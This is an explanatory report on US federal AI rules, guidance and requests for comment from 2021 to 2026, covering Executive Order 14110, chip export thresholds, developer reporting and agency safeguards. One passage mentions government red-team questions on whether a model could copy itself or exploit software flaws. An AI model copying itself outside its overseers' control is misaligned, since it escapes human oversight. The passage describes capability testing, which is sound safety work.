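# US federal AI rules, guidance and requests for comment under President Biden, 2021 to 2025

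## Rules, guidance and requests for comment: what each kind of document could do

Between January 2021 and January 2025, under President Joe Biden, US federal agencies issued many documents on artificial intelligence (AI). Some were binding regulations, such as the Commerce Department's limits on which advanced chips companies could sell abroad. Others explained how an agency interpreted an existing law, offered advice, or asked the public for comment. The agencies included bank supervisors, civil rights offices, the health department and the telephone regulator.

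Many agencies were involved because Congress passed no general law on AI. The administration therefore relied on powers that agencies already held for other purposes, such as controlling exports, policing discrimination in credit, or preparing industry for national defence. Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) described officials drawing companies into regulatory efforts "absent binding law". The powers differed in scope, and the kinds of document agencies issued differed in legal force. Those differences explain much of what happened after Donald Trump succeeded Biden on 20 January 2025.

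### Whom each document binds

| Document | What it is | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law that Congress passes | Everyone it covers, agencies included | Congress repeals it, or a court strikes it down |
| Executive order | A president's written instruction to federal agencies | The agencies; companies only where a statute lets an agency reach them | A later president revokes it, at once |
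| Final rule | A regulation that an agency adopts under a statute, normally after public comment | Everyone it covers | The agency adopts a new rule, a court sets it aside, or Congress overrides it |
| Interim final rule | A regulation that takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments on it | Everyone it covers | As for a final rule |
| Proposed rule | A draft regulation that an agency publishes for comment | Nobody, until the agency makes it final | The agency withdraws it or never finishes it |
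| Guidance | An agency's statement of how it reads or will apply the law | It creates no new legal duty for the public | The agency withdraws or replaces it, usually without asking for comments |
| Voluntary framework | A method that organisations may choose to follow | Nobody, unless a contract, rule or statute demands its use | The publisher revises or withdraws it |
| Request for comment | A published set of questions to the public, also called a request for information | Nobody | The deadline for answers passes |

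Rules are slow to make and slow to remove because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons for the final text. The agency has to repeat these steps to repeal the rule, and a court can examine its reasons. The act lets an agency issue a rule first and take comments later in some cases, such as when it has good cause or the subject is foreign affairs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its main chip controls this way, as interim final rules.

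Guidance is easy to withdraw, but withdrawing it does not change the underlying statute. A lender whose software discriminates by race breaks the same law whether or not a regulator has published guidance on the subject. Guidance does not bind the public, but it can bind officials, as the White House budget office's 2024 memorandum on government use of AI did. A document's label does not determine its legal status. According to one ruling on export controls, even a press release can count as a rule.

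### A white paper and a voluntary framework

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had the grandest title of these documents and no legal force at all. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, published it in October 2022. It set out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services:

- systems should be safe and effective;
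- they should not discriminate;
- they should protect personal data;
- people should receive notice that a system is in use and an explanation of its results;
- people should be able to turn to a human instead.

The Blueprint's technical companion described practices for putting each principle into effect. The legal notice, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this Document*, classed the Blueprint as a white paper that was "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It added that following the principles might not satisfy existing law, and that they did not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including police and intelligence work. Arnold & Porter's *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) suggested that the administration may have chosen this form because it saw how hard it would be to get a bill through the next Congress.

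The Blueprint was not binding, but it still had an effect through other documents. It served as a draft for the budget office's memorandum, which bound most of the executive branch. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, traced provisions of the memorandum directly back to the Blueprint. Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum, so she is well informed but has a stake in the answer. The paper also compares the texts side by side, and that comparison does not depend on her word.

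The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress had asked for the framework in a 2020 statute and specified that it be voluntary. It divides the work of handling AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which patients will need intensive care. Under NIST's framework, governing means naming the people who answer for the system and writing down who may switch it off. Mapping means recording what the software is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong, perhaps because the developer trained it on patients much younger than the hospital's own. Measuring means running the software on the hospital's past records, counting the missed cases overall and for each patient group, and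 repeating the test once the system is in use. Managing means acting on those results, and the hospital may install the software, use it only as a second opinion, or drop it. Governing continues throughout, including after the system goes live. NIST set no pass mark, so the hospital decides how many missed cases are too many. This makes the framework usable almost anywhere, but it also means that an organisation can follow it faithfully and still accept a poor system.

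Biden later tried to give the framework more force through his 2023 executive order on AI. He told the Department of Homeland Security to work the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and told officials to then take steps towards making suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. Homeland Security published the guidelines, but no general mandate was in force when Trump revoked the order.

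### Two requests for comment

In March 2021 five financial regulators issued a joint request with 17 questions about how banks and other lenders were using AI. They were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the National Credit Union Administration. Several questions concerned explainability, meaning how far anyone can say why a model produced a given result. The regulators asked which methods lenders used to explain complex models after the fact, and where those methods fell short. They also asked how lenders checked data quality, and for which purposes they used "alternative" data, such as information that does not appear in a traditional credit report. Other questions covered models that keep changing as new data arrive, since earlier test results may no longer describe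 how such a model behaves.

The questions on fair lending were the most closely tied to existing legal duties. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending and gives rejected applicants a right to the main reasons for the refusal. The regulators asked how a lender could test an AI model for bias and how it could identify those reasons when a model had made the decision.

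The 2021 request gave regulators a public file of answers but placed no new duty on lenders, and no joint rule on AI in lending followed during Biden's term. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used its own guidance to address the reasons lenders must give for denying credit. In 2024, regulators adopted a joint rule on software that estimates house prices. The White House counted it among its AI achievements, but Congress had ordered the rule in 2010.

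In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, requested comment on what kinds of audit, assessment or certification could give people good reason to trust an AI system. It received more than 1,400 comments. NTIA's March 2024 report recommended that federal agencies write guidelines for AI audits and auditors. It also called for standard disclosures about a system's training data, performance and limits, some in a short form like a food nutrition label. For high-risk systems, it recommended that the government require independent evaluations where needed. The report also proposed a national register of high-risk uses and conditions on companies that sell to the government.

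NTIA had no power to impose any of this. Requiring audits across the economy would have taken a statute, or a series of rules from agencies with authority over particular industries. The request produced a detailed proposal and a record of who supported or opposed it, which is about as much as a request for comment can produce.

### Executive Order 14110

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight weeks after the Blueprint, and public attention to AI rose sharply. The White House collected voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which fills 36 pages in the Federal Register. It lists eight aims: safe and secure AI; innovation and competition; support for workers; equity and civil rights; consumer protection;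 privacy; sound use of AI by the government; and American leadership abroad.

Nearly all of the operative text of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI consists of instructions to named officials, often with a deadline. The documents Biden ordered were of very different kinds. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines on testing, and the budget office had to produce a memorandum for agencies. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to propose regulations for cloud computing companies and to start requiring reports from developers of dual-use foundation models, the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Only the reporting requirement applied directly to private companies, under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

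The order's definition of "agency" left out the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Biden could only encourage to act. Its closing section ruled out any right that a private party could enforce against the government in court, so a citizen could not use the order to sue a department that missed a deadline.

*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 150 separate requirements in the executive order, for which more than 50 federal bodies had the main responsibility. Recruiting AI specialists into government accounted for 21 of them, nearly as many as the 23 on safety testing, critical infrastructure and weapons risks combined. About 72 percent of the requirements had a deadline, and 94 percent of those deadlines fell within a year. The researchers suggested that the deadlines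 were short partly because a new president might revoke the order, which later happened.

On the executive order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all". Outside researchers could confirm part of that. After 90 days, the White House had reported 21 requirements then due as complete. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) required public evidence other than the White House's own fact sheet. Its researchers verified 11 of the 21 as fully implemented, judged eight to be in progress and could not confirm two. At 180 days, they could confirm 49 of 69 requirements, or 71 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*.

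An action may have happened even if it could not be confirmed. Homeland Security kept its assessments of risks to critical infrastructure private, as one would expect. Commerce did not disclose which companies had to report on their models, so Stanford HAI marked that requirement "in progress", while the White House listed it as "implemented". Security does not explain every lack of public evidence, though. The researchers found no specific evidence of a new working group at the Department of Transportation beyond the fact sheet.

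*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined a sample of 13 requirements on management and staffing that were due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully carried out all 13. This was a better record than Stanford HAI found for the first Trump administration's AI orders and statute, where it could verify the completion of fewer than 40 percent of requirements. But Stanford last updated its tracker in June 2024, so its figures can't confirm or refute the White House's claim about the full year. The claim seems plausible for the formal tasks, but nobody outside government has confirmed it in full.

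"Completed" also meant only that an agency had done what it was instructed to do. Biden had told Commerce to *propose* regulations requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train very large models. Commerce published a proposal in January 2024, and the White House correctly listed the item as implemented, but the proposal did not require any cloud company to report anything.

### Revocation and review

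Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with 77 other orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation immediately ended the order's instructions to agencies but did not automatically cancel actions they had already taken under it. Trump told two of his policy directors to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

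Three days later Trump signed an order specific to AI, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three White House officials were to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and identify any actions that might obstruct that policy. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, "or propose" doing so, as far as the law allowed. An agency usually cannot rescind a final rule just by announcing it and has to start with a proposal. In such cases, Trump told agencies to grant every available exemption until they could complete the change.

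President Trump gave the budget office 60 days to revise its memoranda on AI, and according to GAO it then issued two new ones. He gave White House advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. In the plan, published in July 2025, they recommended that NIST keep the Risk Management Framework but remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 also left older legal powers in place. Biden had partly based his cloud computing instructions on the national emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. In March 2025 the White House notified Congress that the order had been revoked and that the emergency remained in effect.

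## Export controls on AI chips and model weights

Biden's export rules bound private companies and carried criminal and civil penalties. They rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not affect them. Under that act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods, software and technology that companies may not send to certain destinations without a licence. Each entry must be exact enough for an exporter to tell whether it covers a product. BIS defined the AI chips on the list mainly by how fast they calculate.

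BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the last of Biden's main chip rules, gives the reasoning for the controls. BIS had concluded that foreign military and intelligence services, China's above all, would use advanced AI to plan faster, improve their weapons and monitor citizens. Training the most advanced AI takes large clusters of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designed most of them. Officials can also count chips and stop them at a border, which is much harder to do with know-how.

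### How a threshold picks out a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, and its TPP is still 624 × 8 = 4,992. Multiplying by bit length stops a seller from lowering a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at a different bit length.

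In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for sales to China of any chip that scored at least 4,800 on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both thresholds, with a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS included link speed because developers split the training of a large model across many chips, which must constantly pass results to one another. The same rule covered chips for supercomputers, which it defined by the power of the whole machine. KPMG (2022) quoted a threshold of 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision within a set volume.

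By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 and needed no export licence. Nvidia then sold a version of its next chip, the H100, with slower links as the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so slower links had not kept Chinese developers from training strong models.

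BIS dropped the link test in October 2023. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old tests with two "simplified control paragraphs". The stricter paragraph covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its links, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres, as the export rules count it. The density test closed off another workaround, in which a buyer combines many small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, into a system as powerful as one built from large chips.

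The second paragraph covered somewhat weaker chips, with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A seller could notify BIS of a planned sale of these chips to China instead of applying for a full licence. BIS also extended the controls to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever those companies operated.

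Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below all of these limits. The table lists each chip's score, calculated from Nvidia's published speeds and chip sizes.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China, October 2022 test | Covered by October 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
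| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20's TPP was 32 points below the 2,400 threshold and only 15 percent of the H100's. But TPP does not account for memory, and the H20 could read its memory faster than the standard H100. Memory speed matters when a chatbot writes an answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers the neural network has learned) again and again as the text grows. The H20 was therefore weak for training a model but quite good for running one.

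In December 2024, BIS put controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips depend on, and on more of the tools and software for making advanced chips. These measures were meant to hold back China's own chip industry. They did not stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, which already had its memory built in. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and in July the administration said it would grant the licences.

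A separate Treasury Department rule, in force since 2 January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI, and bans investment in those developing models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Congress wrote a version of these restrictions into statute in December 2025.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued an interim final rule that became known as the AI diffusion rule. It dealt with large numbers of chips going to any country, whereas earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips out of particular countries. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries the earlier controls did not cover. The new rule required a licence for the most powerful chips worldwide, with exemptions for buyers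 BIS trusted.

The exemptions depended on where a buyer was located and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters:

- **Allies.** Companies based in the United States or 18 partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy without a licence once they had certified that they would meet certain conditions.
- **Embargoed countries.** China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others stayed under the existing restrictions, and BIS would normally refuse a licence.
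- **Capped countries.** Everyone else, including Poland, Israel, Singapore, India and Brazil, could buy limited amounts. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, compared these countries to train passengers in coach, kept at a distance from first class.

BIS wrote the limits for capped countries in TPP. Dividing by 15,824 turns them into H100s.

| Limit | TPP | H100s, approximately |
|---|---|---|
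| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| All licensed sales to one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One approved national operator in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

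The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave its figures in "advanced GPUs" without naming a model. It almost certainly meant the Nvidia H100, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. At that rate, 1,700 GPUs come to 26,900,800 TPP, almost exactly the export rule's annual limit of 26,900,000 for low-volume shipments without a license.

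A Polish company that wanted 1,000 H100s, or about 15.8 million TPP, could buy them directly from an exporter without a licence, though the exporter would have to notify BIS. Ordering through subsidiaries would not increase the company's allowance, because BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) counted all orders against the ultimate parent company. An order for 10,000 would need a licence. BIS would presume approval, and the order would use a fifth of Poland's allocation. An order for 60,000 would exceed the allocation, so BIS would presume denial.

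Chips sent to approved data-centre operators, or "validated end users", did not count against a country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). To be approved, operators had to accept detailed requirements on physical security, cybersecurity, staff and suppliers. An operator based in an allied country could apply once and then build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but it could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An operator from a capped country needed separate approval for each country, and its limit rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set that limit about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced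 models to need.

The rule also introduced the first US export control specifically on AI model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the chips that trained it, and a copy can be sent abroad almost instantly. The control covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations, the same threshold that Executive Order 14110 had used for reporting. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) described exclusions for models whose weights the developer had published and for closed models less powerful than the best published one. Companies from allied countries could still store controlled weights in capped countries if the facility met security standards. The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to US rules, though Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this. The rule placed no new restriction on customers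 who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

By a rough calculation that assumes H100s sustain 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 1,700 of them would need almost five years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for the weights controls, and 50,000 would need about two months. The small-order allowance was therefore too small for frontier training, but a country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could have trained a model above the threshold. The cap would have limited how many such models the country could train and how quickly it could follow the leading developers to larger ones.

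### The dispute over the caps

Nvidia criticised the rule on the day of its release. It said that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret, that the rule would weaken American competitiveness, and that it would control technology already common in gaming computers. The complaint about gaming computers was the weakest, because a licence exception let companies send chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres to most of the world. But a country that could not buy enough American chips had a reason to look for Chinese ones, so the complaint about competition was harder to answer.

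Allied governments objected to how BIS had grouped them. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the allied group. The European Commission said it was concerned about the restrictions on the others, and argued that letting the whole union buy chips without limits was in America's own interest. Gibson Dunn noted that the capped group mixed close allies, including NATO members, with countries that US officials regarded as smuggling risks. The firm's reading was that Washington did not think any of these countries' governments had adopted strong enough controls on advanced chips and computing power.

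The rule's defenders replied that it would barely affect most buyers. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell below the small-order limit and would be processed faster. The caps gave large buyers a reason to accept American security standards, since governments and companies that did so could have more chips. Officials also wanted to keep frontier training in the United States. Anthropic, an American AI developer, supported the rule in April 2025 but asked for a lower small-order limit because smugglers could split a large purchase into many small ones.

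Both sides' predictions depended on whether the capped countries had a good alternative to American chips. Most would probably have accepted the conditions if they had none, but if Chinese chips were close to good enough, the caps would have led customers to switch to Chinese suppliers. BIS never enforced the caps, so neither prediction was tested.

### Non-enforcement and the Government Accountability Office

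Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, and that it would formally rescind and replace it. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, so exporters who ignored it during that time were still violating a regulation.

The 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual duty to publish a draft for public comment, so that duty cannot explain the delay. BIS relied on the exemption when it issued another chip rule in January 2026.

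In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (12 May 2026), the audit agency GAO considered whether Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress. The 1996 act requires agencies to submit each new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning it. Commerce argued that its press release was only the first step towards a new regulation and a statement about how it would use its enforcement staff. GAO agreed that Commerce did not have to submit the planned rescission, which was not yet final. But it held that the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit, because it applied to every exporter, took effect at once and in practice removed the licensing and reporting duties that the diffusion rule had imposed.

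The decision did not reinstate the diffusion rule, because GAO cannot make an agency enforce a rule. It mattered to Congress, which can use a fast-track procedure to overturn an agency's action only if that action counts as a rule.

### The January and November 2026 rules

While the diffusion rule went unenforced, the administration loosened the controls on China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China and Macau, though sellers still need a licence. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, with more and faster memory.

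The new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS thus now had a measure of memory bandwidth, which TPP had not captured in the H20. The seller must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and its shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in China than for one abroad.

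The administration withdrew a draft global rule on chip exports in March 2026. On 31 May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign units had needed a licence since November 2023. A Chinese developer that could not import chips could still rent the same chips in another country's data centre, because BIS had taken the view since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, was suspected of selling such access.

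BIS addressed this in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, less than half of the diffusion rule's small-order allowance. At the 40 percent rate used above, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the limit also applies to computing far below the scale of frontier training. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites.

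Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS rescinded most of the rest of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. BIS kept an exception for companies that make or develop chips, and it still applies US controls worldwide to advanced chips made in foreign factories with American technology. In place of worldwide licensing, it restored the earlier list of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Qualifying American companies can still send chips to their own operations in those five countries without a licence.

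In January 2025 Gibson Dunn expected much of the diffusion rule to survive, because Trump also wanted to close loopholes in export controls. The caps and the control on model weights did not last, but concern about rented computing continued and led to a stricter rule. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face export restrictions. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

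## Reporting, testing and risk management for AI developers and federal agencies

Export controls limited where companies could send chips but gave officials little information about the models American developers were training in the United States. Biden tried to get that information by requiring developers to report it. He also required federal agencies to check their own AI systems before using them. The government surveyed developers only once, but most of the agency checks are still in force in a shorter form.

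### The survey and the proposed reporting rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in Executive Order 14110, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies that it believed were developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed a rule that would have replaced this single request with regular reports. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the survey as a pilot.

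BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. The president can also require any person to provide reports needed to administer the act, including for studies of what industry can produce. BIS argued in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military vehicles, satellites and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know which companies could produce the most capable models, and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defence work.

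Either of two activities would have triggered a report:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, building or coming to possess a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second.

A cluster at the second threshold, 10^20 operations per second, would need about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on their 16-bit speed. At its theoretical peak, it would perform 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training runs are much slower, and at 40 percent of the peak the same run would take about 29 days.

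Companies would have notified BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October of what they planned to do in the next six months. A developer that decided in March to start a large training run in August would have had to include it in the April notice. BIS would then have sent questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer, so officials could have read the answers before training began. But a developer that chose to start a 29-day run in late April could have finished it before the July notice was due.

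BIS's questions would have covered the company's training plans, who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them from theft. BIS would also have asked for the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. It wanted to know whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help someone make a biological weapon. The proposal would not have let BIS delay or block a model, whatever the company answered.

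BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a small amount of work for a business that can afford 100,000 chips.

### Legal authority and computing power as a measure

Critics argued that Biden was stretching a statute about defence supplies to supervise commercial software. BIS replied that it had long surveyed industries important to defence, and that the act treats the competitiveness of American industry as part of the country's ability to defend itself. The act's wording on reports is broad enough to support BIS. Its case was weaker on the link to defence production, because many of the safety questions would have applied equally to a model that no military supplier used. BIS answered that industry also had to prepare for enemies who might use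 such models. The Supreme Court had ruled in June 2024 that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so BIS would have had to persuade a court that its reading was correct.

The other main objection was that computing power is a poor measure of danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between training compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, because better data and methods let developers get more out of smaller training runs. DeepSeek's V3, for example, competed with leading American models, although by a standard estimate its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. A small model trained on biological data could also be more dangerous than a large chatbot.

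Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defended computing thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate the operations in a training run before it starts, when there is no model to test. The threshold also spares small companies the cost of reporting. BIS planned to use it as a first filter, sending detailed questions after a company had notified it, and expected to update the figure as technology changed. It also planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a threshold of 10^23 operations. These arguments justify using computing power to decide which developers to question, but a threshold can still miss capable models trained with less computing power.

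Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and it never did. The draft cited the order as part of its legal authority, so the revocation removed the instruction BIS had been carrying out.

### Foreign customers of cloud companies

Developers can rent computing clusters instead of owning them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would have had to collect details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

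The proposed rule for cloud companies would have covered a gap in the reporting rule, which applied only to Americans, people in the United States and organisations set up under US law. Without it, a foreign company renting American computers could have trained a model above the threshold without telling BIS. But the proposal depended on cloud companies being able to identify their customers and what they were training, and a customer could hide both by using a subsidiary or a reseller. Commerce did not finalise the proposal before Biden left office. The export rule of November 2026 addresses part of this problem by restricting chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

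### Voluntary testing and open model weights

NIST's work with developers was voluntary. In July 2024, it supplemented its AI Risk Management Framework with a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The profile lists 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions for managing them. The risks include models presenting false statements as fact and helping with chemical and biological weapons.

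NIST also housed the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration had set up to develop tests for advanced models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release, though the institute had no power to stop a release. The institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release that December. It solved 45 percent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best of the earlier models tested. It also completed three cryptography challenges that none of those models had. The testers gave o1 limited time and particular tools, so they could have missed some of its capabilities.

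In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the centre remained within NIST and continued to test models and make voluntary agreements with companies.

Testing before release matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies and anyone who has one can remove the model's safeguards. Published weights also let researchers examine a model closely and let small companies build on it without paying its developer. Biden asked the telecommunications agency NTIA to study the effects of publishing weights, and in February 2024 it requested public comment on the risks, the benefits and possible rules.

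NTIA advised in July 2024 that the government should monitor open models but not restrict them for now. It compared the risk of publishing weights with the existing risk from closed models, search engines and other technology, and found too little evidence that the added risk justified restrictions. It recommended collecting evidence, deciding in advance which signs of danger would call for action, and keeping the ability to act on them. BIS likewise left published weights out of its export control on models in January 2025.

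Trump returned to early government access to AI models in June 2026 with an order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finalised the framework in August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the framework was voluntary "in name only".

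### Safeguards for the government's own AI

A president has much more control over federal agencies than over private developers. On 28 March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It gave each agency 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and required most agencies to publish a yearly list of their AI uses. Its strictest requirements applied to two categories of AI:

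- **Safety-impacting AI** could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.
- **Rights-impacting AI** had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to important government services.

A system belonged to a category if its output was a "principal basis" for a decision or action of that kind. OMB also listed uses it presumed to be covered, such as controlling a dam, identifying criminal suspects or deciding who could receive a government benefit. Unlike NIST in its framework, OMB thus chose some of the risks agencies had to manage, drawing on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

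#### A simple model of veterans' health

The Department of Veterans Affairs uses the Care Assessment Needs score to rank patients by their risk of going into hospital or dying within a set period. Staff can use the ranking to decide whom to contact first. The system is a set of logistic regressions, a statistical method much older than modern AI. Each regression multiplies data about a patient by weights estimated from past records, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z to a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z).

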